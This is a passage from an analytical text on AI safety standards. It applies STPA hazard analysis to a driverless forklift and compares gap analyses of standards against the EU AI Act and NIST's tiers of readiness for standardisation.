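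A single well-documented incident is enough to put a hazard on a committee's list, but a lack of incidents is weak evidence that the hazard doesn't exist, especially for a product that has just gone on sale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has surveyed experts about which risks will cause the most severe harm, both if current practice continues and with pragmatic mitigation. Their answers can help set priorities where there are no incidents yet, although they are forecasts.

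### Hazard analysis of a single system

Hazard analysis avoids some of these problems by considering one system in a known setting. Machinery engineers usually carry out a *hazard and risk assessment*, in which they list the situations the machine will work in and what could go wrong in each. They then rate every hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. The worse the combined rating, the more reliable the protective function has to be.

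A driverless forklift's failure to brake for a person in a shared aisle would get a very high rating, because the injury could be fatal, people walk there all day, and someone with their back turned has no chance to escape. The same failure in a fenced aisle that people enter twice a year would get a lower rating. These ratings are still judgements, but people who know the warehouse can debate them because they concern specific situations.

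This method works best when harm comes from something breaking. Machine-learning systems can cause harm while every component does what its designers built it to do. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts carry it out in five steps:

1. They decide which losses to prevent, such as a death, and identify the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as a forklift moving towards a person it can no longer avoid.
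2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they give and what feedback they receive. Controllers can be software, people or organisations.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.
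4. They work out why a controller might do this. The scenarios they look for include missing feedback, a misunderstanding of the situation and a faulty component.
5. They turn the results into requirements.

Analysts can also derive requirements directly from hazards by inverting them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI models, derives a constraint that safeguards and oversight must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. The constraint is reasonable, but two testers would have no common way to check it. Inversion is quick, but the more useful requirements tend to come from the later steps, where analysts have to consider particular commands and causes.

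STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. Analysts assume the worst case and try to rule it out, so they usually need a separate assessment to decide which unsafe control actions matter most.

### Two studies that applied STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three quite different systems. The first is a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second is an insulin-dosing program under development in Canada, which uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The third is the use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos.

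They found that the steps of STPA carried over, with some adaptation. They added losses beyond safety, such as loss of privacy, and let components change roles in the control structure. For example, the sepsis program is an adviser if doctors are free to ignore it, but in effect a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. They also identified causes of harm that analysts don't usually consider for machines with fixed abilities, such as a developer retraining a model until its capabilities outgrow the safeguards.

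The sepsis program is the paper's best argument for hazard analysis. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusts it too much, or doesn't understand why an alarm went off, could still misdiagnose a baby. A taxonomy might list both inaccuracy and over-reliance, but the harm here comes from the two together, and analysts find it only if they examine the model and the doctor as one system.

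These cases don't show how much STPA finds that other methods would miss, because Rismani and colleagues did not run another method on the same systems. The results also depend on the analyst. One author carried out all three analyses, and the one for the insulin program involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds repeat an analysis and compare their lists.

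In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) measured how often unsafe actions occurred. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated delivery drone to fly through a forest. A single neural network controlled the whole flight, so they could not represent navigation and tree avoidance as separate controllers. Instead, they divided the mission into phases and tested each one. For obstacle avoidance, they identified four unsafe control actions: failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there is none, reacting too late, and swerving by the wrong amount.

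They then had the drone fly around a tree in different winds:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced the failures mainly to manoeuvres that were too large or too small, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. This wind limit is a candidate requirement, and a taxonomy could not have supplied the figure.

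The number deserves some suspicion, though. A 95% success rate means that one flight in twenty failed in conditions classed as safe. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres allowed by the study's own requirements. The perfect score in still air came from only 20 flights, so it is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%. The experiment clearly shows that wind makes this drone perform worse, but the 95% threshold was a choice, and it would be a very bad one for a machine that moves among people.

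### A forklift that misses a person

The driverless forklift from the earlier example brakes when its neural network marks a person within three metres. Suppose a worker is crouching beside a pallet, the network doesn't mark her, and the forklift hits her.

This failure belongs under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", in the MIT domain taxonomy. In the taxonomy of Perlo and colleagues, it is a physical risk of the type "accidental harm". They list possible causes including hardware faults, a lack of semantic understanding, and a mismatch between the real world and the data or simulations used in training. The two labels are compatible because the MIT label describes what was wrong with the system, while the other describes what happened to the worker. But their agreement is not independent evidence, since the MIT repository includes the paper by Perlo and colleagues among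 its sources.

Small changes to the scenario bring in other categories. If the network misses people with dark skin more often, the MIT subdomain on unequal performance across groups also applies. The subdomain on over-reliance applies if a human driver had stopped watching the aisle because the automatic brake usually works. These categories are useful reminders of what to investigate, but none of them specifies the distance at which the network must detect a person.

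The causal taxonomy is less helpful and could mislead. It would most obviously classify the harm as caused by an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment, even though a likely explanation is that the developers collected too few pictures of crouching people, which was a human decision before deployment. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, though they warn that many risks arise from both humans and AI. In this case, the most useful technical requirement might be about the developers' choice of data.

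STPA begins with the control structure. The braking software controls the motor and brakes, and relies on the network to locate people. A warehouse supervisor sets the routes and maximum speed, and restarts the forklift after a stop. The manufacturer trains the network and sends out updates.

The next question is when the software has to brake. The forklift needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

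where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay between the camera capturing an image and the brakes taking hold, *a* the deceleration, and *m* a safety margin. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes a real autonomous forklift for construction sites, bases its collision warnings on similar quantities, together with the predicted movement of the obstacle. With invented but plausible values of 2 m/s, half a second, 2 m/s² and half a metre, the forklift needs 2.5 metres to stop for someone standing still. The three-metre rule is then just sufficient. At 4 m/s it needs 6.5 metres, and the rule is useless.

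The same arithmetic shows how many times in a row the network can miss the worker. If the camera takes ten images a second, the forklift moves 20 centimetres between images. It has half a metre to spare, so two consecutive misses would not affect the safety margin, but three would. An average error rate does not show whether misses are consecutive. A network that misses 5% of images at random is much less dangerous than one that misses 5% because it never recognises anyone crouching.

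Going through the four kinds of unsafe control action gives a first set of requirements:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Candidate requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't brake for a person in the forklift's path | The training images included few crouching people | Within three metres, the network must not miss a person in more than two consecutive images, for a stated list of postures, clothing and lighting |
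| The software brakes hard when nobody is there, and the load falls on someone nearby | The network marks a shadow as a person | A limit on false stops per hour of operation, and gentler braking with a raised load where the distance allows |
| The software brakes too late | The network is slow, or the person steps out from behind a rack | At most half a second from image to braking, and a lower speed near blind corners |
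| The software releases the brake too soon | The network loses sight of the person when she bends down | The forklift stays still until someone confirms that the path is clear |

The requirement on blind corners shows the advantage of looking beyond the network. If a worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead, a forklift moving at 2 m/s will hit him even if the network recognises him in the first image, so better image recognition could not prevent the collision. At 1 m/s, the forklift stops in time because it needs only 1.25 metres, including the safety margin. The last requirement in the table also has a precedent in *ADAPT*, where the forklift remains stationary after an emergency stop until an operator tells it to resume.

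The rest of the control structure suggests further requirements. The supervisor might raise the maximum speed to meet a deadline, so the software should reject any speed at which the forklift cannot stop within three metres. An update might improve the network overall but make it worse at detecting crouching people, so the manufacturer should repeat the tests before releasing it. Dust on the lens might make an occupied aisle look empty, so the forklift should check its camera and slow down when the view is poor. Staff tired of false stops might switch the detector off, so the forklift should not drive itself while the detector is off.

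Some of these candidates are closer to a finished rule than others. The limit on false stops has no number yet. The limit on missed images has one, but it holds only for the assumed speed, delay and brakes. It still has to be turned into a test, and because no network will meet it every time, it also needs a permitted failure rate. The requirement to detect people by camera may be too narrow. The forklift in *ADAPT* can use a laser scanner, which detects obstacles of any kind without having to recognise them as people. The forklift's designers considered the scanner safer than their cameras because of its wider field of view. A committee might do better to require that the forklift stop for a person and leave the choice of sensor to the manufacturer.

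The candidate requirements for a warehouse truck belong in different documents. A limit on the number of images in which the system misses a person could go into a horizontal standard for systems that detect people. A requirement on braking with a raised load fits only in a vertical standard for industrial trucks. A speed limit for blind corners depends partly on how the warehouse owner arranges the racks.

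## Comparing legal requirements with existing standards: gap analysis

Some of the forklift's candidate requirements may already be in a published standard. A gap analysis would show the committee which ones, so that it could adopt the existing text and spend its time on the rest. Researchers and standards bodies produced five gap analyses in support of the AI Act between 2021 and 2025. Four used requirements from the Act or its drafts, and the fifth used requirements drawn mainly from a model of computer security. All five found that existing documents cover part of what is needed, but they differ on how much, mostly because they used different criteria for what counts as "covering" a requirement.

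### From legal text to scores

Nativi and De Nigris made the first and most elaborate comparison, in 2021. They collected nearly 140 documents, kept about 90, mostly horizontal ones, and matched these to the Act's requirements using abstracts and experts' opinions. Where the experts disagreed, Nativi and De Nigris kept every answer. This first mapping could not show which part of a requirement a document addressed, or how thoroughly.

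They therefore put 22 of the documents through a closer analysis. Sixteen came from ISO and IEC, and six from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which can adopt European standards just as CEN and CENELEC can. The analysis had seven steps:

1. They split the legal text into clauses. The Act's eight requirements became 24 sub-requirements. Human oversight, for example, has three, which cover the harms that oversight should prevent, who puts the measures in place, and what the person in charge must understand and be able to do.
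2. They drew up a list of keywords for each requirement. The list for record keeping was "record", "log", "monitor", "control", "data provenance", "input" and "database".
3. A program searched each document for the keywords, took account of where they appeared, and returned them with the surrounding text.
4. Experts read the documents and judged whether each match was relevant to the requirement.
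5. They calculated an *operationalisation index* for each document, which estimates how far it turns the legal requirements into rules that someone can observe and measure.
6. They combined this with four other traits of the document, such as its maturity, in a *suitability index*.
7. They looked for requirements and sub-requirements with low scores or no matches, and reported these as gaps.

The program would not have been enough without the experts. Words like "control" and "input" appear throughout software standards, whatever the subject. But a clause about an emergency stop would match none of the human oversight keywords unless it also mentioned something like safety or risk.

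The operationalisation index is simple to calculate. A sub-requirement scores 1 if the document contains any relevant passage on it, and 0 if it contains none. The document's score for a requirement is the average over its sub-requirements, so a document that addresses three of the four on transparency scores 0.75. Its total score, *O*, is the average over all the requirements on which it scored above zero. (A few published scores can't come from this rule, such as 0.25 for a requirement with two sub-requirements, so the experts presumably gave partial credit now and then.)

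Nativi and De Nigris left the zeros out of the average so as not to penalise specialised documents, but the average can then penalise a document for partly covering additional requirements. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, got a perfect score for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also touches on four other requirements, with scores between 0.25 and 0.5, which pull its total down to 0.51. If ISO and IEC deleted that material, the total would rise to 1. An ETSI report that addresses only one sub-requirement of the whole Act has a total of 0.5, almost the same as the ISO/IEC report's 0.51.

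### Where the 22 documents fell short

Nineteen of the 22 documents scored above zero on at least one requirement. The results varied a good deal between requirements:

| Requirement | Highest score | Documents scoring at least 0.5 | Sub-requirement that no document addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 0.5 | 14 | Practices for systems not trained on data |
| Technical documentation | 0.5 | 3 | Keeping a single technical file |
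| Record keeping | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| Transparency | 1 | 5 | None |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | None |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1 | 11 | None of those scored |
| Risk management | 0.83 | 5 | Children's access to the system |
| Quality management | 1 | 9 | None |

The low score for data is misleading. Fourteen documents cover the datasets used to train and test models, but none of them covers AI systems that don't learn from data, such as programs built from hand-written rules. That gap doesn't affect the forklift's person detector or any other machine-learning component.

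The gap in technical documentation may not need filling either. Nativi and De Nigris pointed out that an annex to the bill already listed what the documentation must contain, and that product standards don't usually cover this subject. The gap on children is more serious. The bill required providers to consider whether children were likely to have access to a high-risk system, and none of the 22 documents would have helped them do so.

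A high score can be misleading too. Three documents scored 1 for human oversight, but Nativi and De Nigris found that they mostly give broad guidance. The two researchers suggested vertical (sector-specific) standards, because how a person should supervise a system depends on what the system does. For example, a warehouse supervisor who can halt a forklift needs different information from a doctor who reads a sepsis alarm.

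The perfect scores for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity deserve the most suspicion. Nativi and De Nigris treated resilience as one sub-requirement covering backup systems, software vulnerabilities and manipulated training data, and they counted a passage on any of these as a match. They also defined a sub-requirement on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, but it is the only one of the 24 missing from their table of results. The European Commission later singled out this hazard in its draft request.

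### Turning the scores into a ranking

A standard that addresses many requirements may still be of little use if it is an early draft or applies only to one industry. The suitability index is meant to take this into account:

S = (w1·O + w2·generality + w3·compliance + w4·type + w5·maturity) / m

The terms are as follows:

- *O* is the total operationalisation index.
- *Generality* is higher for documents that apply across sectors and across different AI techniques.
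- *Compliance* depends on whether there is a formal way to check that someone has followed the document, such as a test procedure or a certification scheme.
- *Type* ranks the kinds of document, with harmonised standards at the top, then international standards, technical specifications, publicly available specifications, guides and technical reports.
- *Maturity* is the stage the document has reached, from a preliminary idea to publication.
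- *w1* to *w5* are weights, which should lie between 0 and 1, and *m* is a factor that keeps the results on a common scale.

The authors have to choose the weights, and the choice can decide which standard comes first. Take two invented standards. Standard A is a draft for one kind of AI with detailed clauses on most of the Act's requirements. Standard B is a published standard for all sectors, with a certification scheme but thinner coverage of the Act. With *w1* set to 1 and the other four weights equal, the totals before division by *m* are:

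| | *O* | Other four terms together | Total if the other weights are 0.2 | Total if the other weights are 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Standard B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

Raising the weights from 0.1 to 0.2 moves B ahead of A into first place, with the order changing at about 0.14. The choice between 0.1 and 0.2 depends on how much someone values a finished document over a relevant one, so it can't be settled by examining the standards.

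Nativi and De Nigris recognised this and used two sets of weights. For those implementing the Act, who could wait for drafts to mature, they set *w1* to 1 and the others to 0.175, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.075. These four average 0.16, close to the point where A and B change places. For AI developers, who need something they can use now, they kept *w1* at 1 and raised the others to 2.8, 2, 4 and 1.2.

The developers' weights exceed the study's limit of 1. The text describes them as a fourfold increase, but they are sixteen times as large as the first set. A fourfold increase would have given 0.7, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, which are within the limit, so the published weights may be a mistake. As printed, and if every term runs from 0 to 1, coverage of the Act can contribute at most 1 of the 11 possible points. Maturity is supposed to matter especially to developers, yet it has the smallest weight of the four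 other terms in both sets.

Nearly the same documents ranked highest under both weightings, and Nativi and De Nigris took this as a sign that those documents were suitable from either point of view. This is fairly weak evidence, because both rankings used the same underlying scores. The second weighting changed the importance of the four other traits relative to coverage but kept the four in the same proportions to one another.

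The six standards chosen as "core" did well on both indexes. They cover measuring classification performance (ISO/IEC 4213), the life cycle of AI systems (5338), risk management (23894), bias (24027), governance (38507) and management systems (42001). ISO/IEC 5469, on AI and functional safety, was not among them, although it scored 1 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and 0.83 for risk management. It probably ranked lower because it was a technical report, the lowest-ranked type of document. For finding material on physical safety, the scores for each requirement were therefore more useful than the final ranking.

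### Scoring depth as well as breadth

The 2021 rule gives a paragraph that mentions a subject the same weight as a chapter that explains what to do about it. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), also at the Joint Research Centre, tried to correct this in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*. They reviewed eight documents from the IEEE, an engineers' association. Five were standards, some still drafts, and three were sets of criteria for certifying AI systems.

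Two experts independently reviewed each document using the same questionnaire. They assessed whether the document covered AI as the Act defines it, applied across sectors, and was mature and detailed enough to use. They also assessed how easily someone could check compliance, what was missing, and how the document fitted with the work of ISO and IEC, and noted which clauses addressed each article of the Act. The experts then met to agree on ratings and scores, and a different group of experts compared the most relevant documents with their ISO/IEC counterparts.

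The scores ran up to 1 and approximated breadth multiplied by depth. For example, a document that dealt with half the paragraphs of an article, in half the ideal level of detail, would score about 0.25. The 2021 method would have given the same document about 0.5. The best IEEE scores were:

| Requirement | Best-scoring IEEE document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | P7001, on transparency | 0.75 |
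| Data and data governance | P7003, on algorithmic bias | 0.60 |
| Risk management | 7000, on ethical design, and P7003 | 0.56 |
| Human oversight | Accountability criteria | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | P2841, on evaluating deep learning | 0.50 |
| Transparency | Transparency criteria | 0.38 |
| Quality management | Accountability criteria and bias criteria | 0.38 |

Soler Garrido and colleagues considered P7001, P7003 and IEEE 7000 the most valuable. Under P7001, developers would record a system's inputs, outputs and decisions, with the time of each, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Such a record would help show what went wrong in the forklift accident Ståhl and Romani imagine. P7001 was a useful discovery because the 2021 study had found very little on record keeping.

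IEEE 7000 describes how designers can consult the people a product will affect, identify the values at stake and turn these into product requirements. This makes it closer to what the Act requires than a standard on managing a company's own risks. But the process leaves the choice of values to the company. A forklift maker could give too little weight to the safety of warehouse staff and still comply with the standard. The process also mostly covers the early stages of development, whereas the Act requires risk management to continue for as long as the system is in use.

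Some of the most useful findings were about wording that a keyword search would have counted as coverage. The transparency criteria use the terms "adequate" and "desirable performance" but give little indication of how to score the evidence, so the result could depend on the assessor. P2841 mentions most of the right subjects, including adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), but gives few practical methods for testing against them. It also evaluates only a single model, although most high-risk products will contain other software.

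Soler Garrido and colleagues warned readers not to rely solely on the scores. Bias, for instance, has no article of its own in the Act but affects most of the articles, so a document about bias can get a modest score on each one and still fill an important need. The scores are also hard for outsiders to check, because the review forms contain only what the two experts agreed on after their meeting and don't show how much they initially disagreed.

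### Why stricter rules produced more gaps

Soler Garrido and colleagues used a longer list of gaps than the 2021 study, even though standards bodies had published more documents since then. The list came from discussions in a JTC 21 advisory group. The group did not count technical reports and other documents without requirements, or early drafts that might not be ready before the Act took effect.

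Reports contain no requirements, so they cannot give a presumption of conformity. In the 2021 study, eleven documents scored at least 0.5 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Excluding reports removes six of these, two from ISO/IEC and four from ETSI, and leaves two of the four documents with a perfect score.

Bias went from covered to uncovered in the same way. Nativi and De Nigris had put ISO/IEC 24027 among their six core standards. It describes sources of bias and ways to measure and treat them, but it failed the first rule because it is a technical report. ISO and IEC had started a technical specification on bias, ISO/IEC 12791, but it failed the second rule because in early 2023 it contained little more than an outline.

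The two studies also reached different verdicts on ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management. Nativi and De Nigris gave it 0.83 for risk management and classed it as a core standard. Soler Garrido and colleagues found it in line with the general process that the Act describes, but said it was mostly guidance, offered little that anyone could assess for compliance, and dealt with risks to organisations. These verdicts don't really conflict, because Nativi and De Nigris assessed whether the standard discusses the right subjects, while Soler Garrido and colleagues assessed whether a provider could use it to meet the law.

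The second question is the better one for a regulator, but the stricter list leaves out information that would be useful to a committee about to start drafting. A gap is much easier to fill when a good technical report exists than when nobody has written anything, and the stricter list does not distinguish between the two cases.

The rule on early drafts is also harder to apply consistently, because reviewers have to predict how a draft will develop. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended P7003 as a source for European work on bias, although parts of it were still undeveloped, because they expected it to turn out well. That may have been sensible, but another reviewer could have applied the same rule and left P7003 out.

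### Comparing the law with a plan

Much of the work on AI standards was still only planned in 2023. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the Act with the standards that JTC 21 was considering, including European ones it had yet to write. They judged how well each would cover the legal text, identified other standards that might help, and in some cases proposed additions to the scope of a planned document. They found that the international standards under consideration already partly covered some of the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 had planned European projects for many of the remaining gaps.

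Doing this early makes changes easier, because adding a sentence to the scope of a project takes much less effort than reopening a standard after the national bodies have voted on it. Three of the eight authors came from the Commission department responsible for the Act. This should have helped them interpret the legal text, but it also means the study was not independent of the Commission, although it was independent of the standards bodies.

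A planned standard doesn't help anyone comply, however, and it will fill a gap only if the committee agrees on a text, finishes it in time and keeps the missing subject in it. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that agreeing on the scope of new projects had often been difficult and had caused delays. Even where an international standard partly covered a requirement, JTC 21 would not necessarily build on it. The committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

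### Starting from security instead of the law

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a gap analysis published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, starts instead with an inventory of published, planned and draft standards. It then assesses how well these protect three properties that security engineers usually care about, which are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data or the system) and availability (the system works when people need it). After that, it covers broader qualities such as robustness, data quality and human oversight, as well as the draft Act.

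They concluded that general standards can reduce some of the risks, because AI is essentially software. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management, and ISO 9001, on quality management, can both help if developers get guidance on applying them to AI. For the forklift, ordinary access controls would make it harder for an intruder to alter the training images on the manufacturer's server.

Those controls would not help if the manufacturer had bought the images from a supplier who had already labelled some crouching workers as boxes. To repair the detector, engineers would need to know which images came from that supplier and which versions of the network they had trained on them. Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards did not seem to deal with this kind of traceability. They also found a lack of robustness metrics and of standards on the skills and tools that assessors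 need.

The finding on robustness is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, in which accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity was among the best-covered requirements. The difference is probably due largely to scoring. Nativi and De Nigris looked for relevant passages, so they could give full marks to a document that discusses robustness at length without settling on a way to measure it. Bezombes and colleagues looked for something an engineer could apply, and noticed that the measurements were missing.

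They also saw a risk that comparing one document at a time would miss. In Europe, the committee JTC 13 handles cybersecurity, while JTC 21 handles the wider qualities of AI. Human oversight falls under JTC 21, but a person watching a system may also be the first to notice an attack. If the committees work separately, each could produce a complete set of standards that doesn't fit with the other's, for instance on how to carry out conformity assessment.

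They acknowledged that their method has limits. The right security measures depend on the system, so no inventory of standards can determine whether a given product is secure. Some techniques were still being researched, and they expected other gaps to become visible only as the technology advanced.

### A standards body reviews its own work

By 2025 the Act was final, and ETSI (2025) published a technical report comparing it with ETSI's own standards and plans. ETSI first counted 109 uses of "standard" in the Act, many of which it dismissed as irrelevant, and 888 uses of "shall", which marks a legal duty. Most of the duties fall on governments and EU institutions, so ETSI applied what it called "crude filtering" to find the few that call for action by standards bodies. It then went through the Act article by article and listed the ETSI work that might help with each.

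Because ETSI read the whole Act, it identified the provisions on energy use, which the Commission's request leaves out. It recommended that its committee on environmental engineering advise companies on how to comply with them.

The report also raises a practical problem with the Act's requirement that high-risk systems log events automatically over their lifetime. An ETSI specification warns that keeping a detailed record of every decision could overload an AI system that makes decisions very quickly. A forklift that analyses ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. The specification therefore aims to make the reasons for decisions clear without storing full evidence for each one. A standard would still have to specify which records to keep, and investigators might later want ones that the manufacturer discarded.

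The Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI pose a different problem, because a standard has to describe what someone should do. For example, a standard can't make a facial recognition system lawful, since the same system may be allowed in one setting and banned in another. ETSI's answer is to require a statement of purpose that a layperson can understand, and disclosure of the data sources and the party liable for errors. This would make a banned use easier to recognise, but it wouldn't stop a user who ignored the statement.

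ETSI's judgements of coverage are generous. It wrote that its reports and specifications "may" meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that its general reports could partly fulfil the duty to improve people's understanding of AI. Under the stricter rules from 2023, most of those reports would not count. ETSI's security committee had not started any projects specifically for the Commission's request, which went to CEN and CENELEC, although its experts can attend JTC 21 meetings. ETSI was also assessing its own work and has an obvious interest in finding its documents relevant. The article-by-article list is still useful to JTC 21 drafters as an index of what ETSI has written.

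### What a matching clause cannot establish

Gap analysis works best when it finds no standard that addresses a requirement. If 22 documents contain no passage on children's access, anyone with the same documents can confirm it. The finding could still be wrong if the analysts overlooked a relevant document. Nativi and De Nigris, for example, left out biometrics, although they knew that many ISO standards existed in that field. Such a mistake is easy to correct, because one document that addresses the requirement is enough to disprove the finding.

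A match is much harder to interpret. Suppose a standard contains this invented clause: "The provider shall test the system's robustness to foreseeable changes in its environment." The clause addresses the Act's robustness requirement, and any of the five studies would probably have counted it as at least partial coverage. Two forklift makers could follow it in different ways. One tests its person detector with dust on the lens, poor light and people in various postures. The other only varies the brightness of the images. Both could reasonably claim to comply, but the second may never discover that its detector misses crouching people.

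A more precise clause wouldn't entirely solve this. Even if the standard listed every posture to test, the forklift might still hit people because the software brakes too late or staff have switched the detector off. How many injuries the clause would prevent depends on how forklifts hurt people in practice, and none of the five studies collected evidence on that. They used only legal texts, standards and experts' opinions of them.

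Researchers could test a clause more directly by giving it to several engineering teams, along with detectors that have known flaws, and counting how many flaws the teams find. If teams that follow the clause find no more than teams without it, the clause adds little, however well it matches the law. Once a standard has been in use for some years, researchers could also compare accident rates at warehouses whose forklifts meet it with rates at warehouses whose forklifts don't, though safer companies may adopt standards sooner, which would skew the comparison. Many of the documents were still drafts in 2021 and 2023, so there was little experience of this kind to study, but an experiment with engineering teams needs only a draft clause.

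## Deciding which gaps are ready for a standard

Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards lacked metrics for the robustness of AI. Experts may have known how to measure robustness but not yet written it into a standard, in which case a committee could start drafting. Or perhaps nobody knew how to measure it well, and a committee that went ahead would only give official status to guesswork. A gap analysis can't show which is the case, because it compares documents with each other and not with the state of the science.

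NIST's plan for standards, reissued in April 2025 with only minor editorial updates, is the most explicit attempt to sort AI topics by readiness. It sorts them into three tiers, which also appear in NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*.

### Four criteria and three tiers

NIST placed topics in tiers according to how far they met four criteria:

- Experts and others affected recognise a well-defined need for an international standard.
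- Involvement from around the world would make the standard faster to write, better, more relevant or more widely used.
- Timely delivery would make the standard much more valuable, for example because other standards will build on it.
- Scientific work exists, or "can be enhanced", to support a technically robust standard.

Only the last criterion is about knowledge, and it is lenient, since a topic can meet it if the missing research merely looks achievable. The other criteria concern how much good a standard would do and who should help write it.

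The top tier contains topics that NIST considers urgent and ready. But it put a topic there if at least one part of it had a strong scientific basis, so most of the topics also include parts that are not ready:

| Top-tier topic | Work that a standard could build on | Parts that need more study |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Existing vocabularies, which need new terms for generative AI | None named |
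| Testing methods and metrics | General methods, such as showing that a test measures what it should; tests for bias | Red-teaming; effects on people in realistic settings; whether mitigations work; which tests suit risks such as those to safety |
| Origins of digital content | Recording a file's history in its metadata | Watermarks; detecting AI-generated content |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, and NIST's own framework | How an organisation should set and apply its risk tolerance |
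| Security and privacy | Research on attacks specific to AI | None named |
| Transparency between developers and users | Standard descriptions of models and datasets | How users should report problems back to developers |
| Training data | Earlier standards on data quality | None named |
| Incident response | Work on what counts as an AI incident | How to deal with different kinds of incident |

The second tier contains three topics that need more work before anyone can write standards for them. One is measuring how much energy and other resources AI models use, which lacks agreed methods. The other two, conformity assessment and datasets for testing, mostly have to wait for other standards. For example, nobody can write a procedure for checking whether a product meets a standard until that standard exists.

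Topics in the third tier need basic research: interpretability and explainability, the division of work between people and AI systems, and the comparison of AI chips by performance and energy use. The line between the second and third tiers is blurry. NIST put the energy use of models in the second tier and that of chips in the third, although a model's energy use depends partly on the chip it runs on.

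For a safety standard, the less mature parts of the top tier matter most. A committee working on the driverless forklift could borrow vocabulary and a format for describing the training images. It would also need to know which tests best predict injuries, whether precautions such as slowing down near blind corners work, and how much risk to tolerate. NIST listed all three kinds of question as needing more study. The 2026 slides list testing methods as "ready for standardization" and leave out these open questions.

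NIST applied its criteria qualitatively and published no scores, so it is hard for outsiders to see how it weighed urgent demand against weak science. It said the field would benefit from more rigorous ways of judging readiness. Part of the scientific criterion could be checked by experiment, for example by testing whether two laboratories get the same result when they apply the same test to the same system. The other criteria would still require judgement.

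Some of the groundwork was also less advanced than the word "ready" suggests. For testing, NIST cited a finished report on bias, an early-stage ISO/IEC specification and its own unpublished document. NIST released that document two years later, and only as a draft, under the title *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". This may well help a forklift maker plan its testing, but it doesn't give two makers a common test.

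### Committees that did not wait

Standards committees have already taken up red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In mid-2025 there was still no agreement on what the term covered. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) notes that some common uses conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. By March 2026, NIST was contributing to two documents on red-teaming in SC 42's series on testing AI. In April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which deals with benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI (Indiplomacy, 2026). The existence of a project doesn't show whether the methods had matured enough by then or the committee's members thought they could not wait any longer.

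For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. The ranking is evidence of a recognised need, NIST's first criterion, but doesn't show that anyone knows what a good specification would contain. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclosed that the company could profit from the recommendations.

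Incident response is another top-tier topic on which basic questions remain open. SC 42 is working on a common data format for incident reports, and NIST is editing it. But agreeing on the fields in a form is easier than agreeing on who must do what after an accident. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026. The summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying, along with monitoring and the collection of evidence. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI under an executive order, as the National Institutes of Health explains in NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

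For some dangers, even the guidance that might come before a standard is unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in late November, is a request for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI.

### Too early or too late

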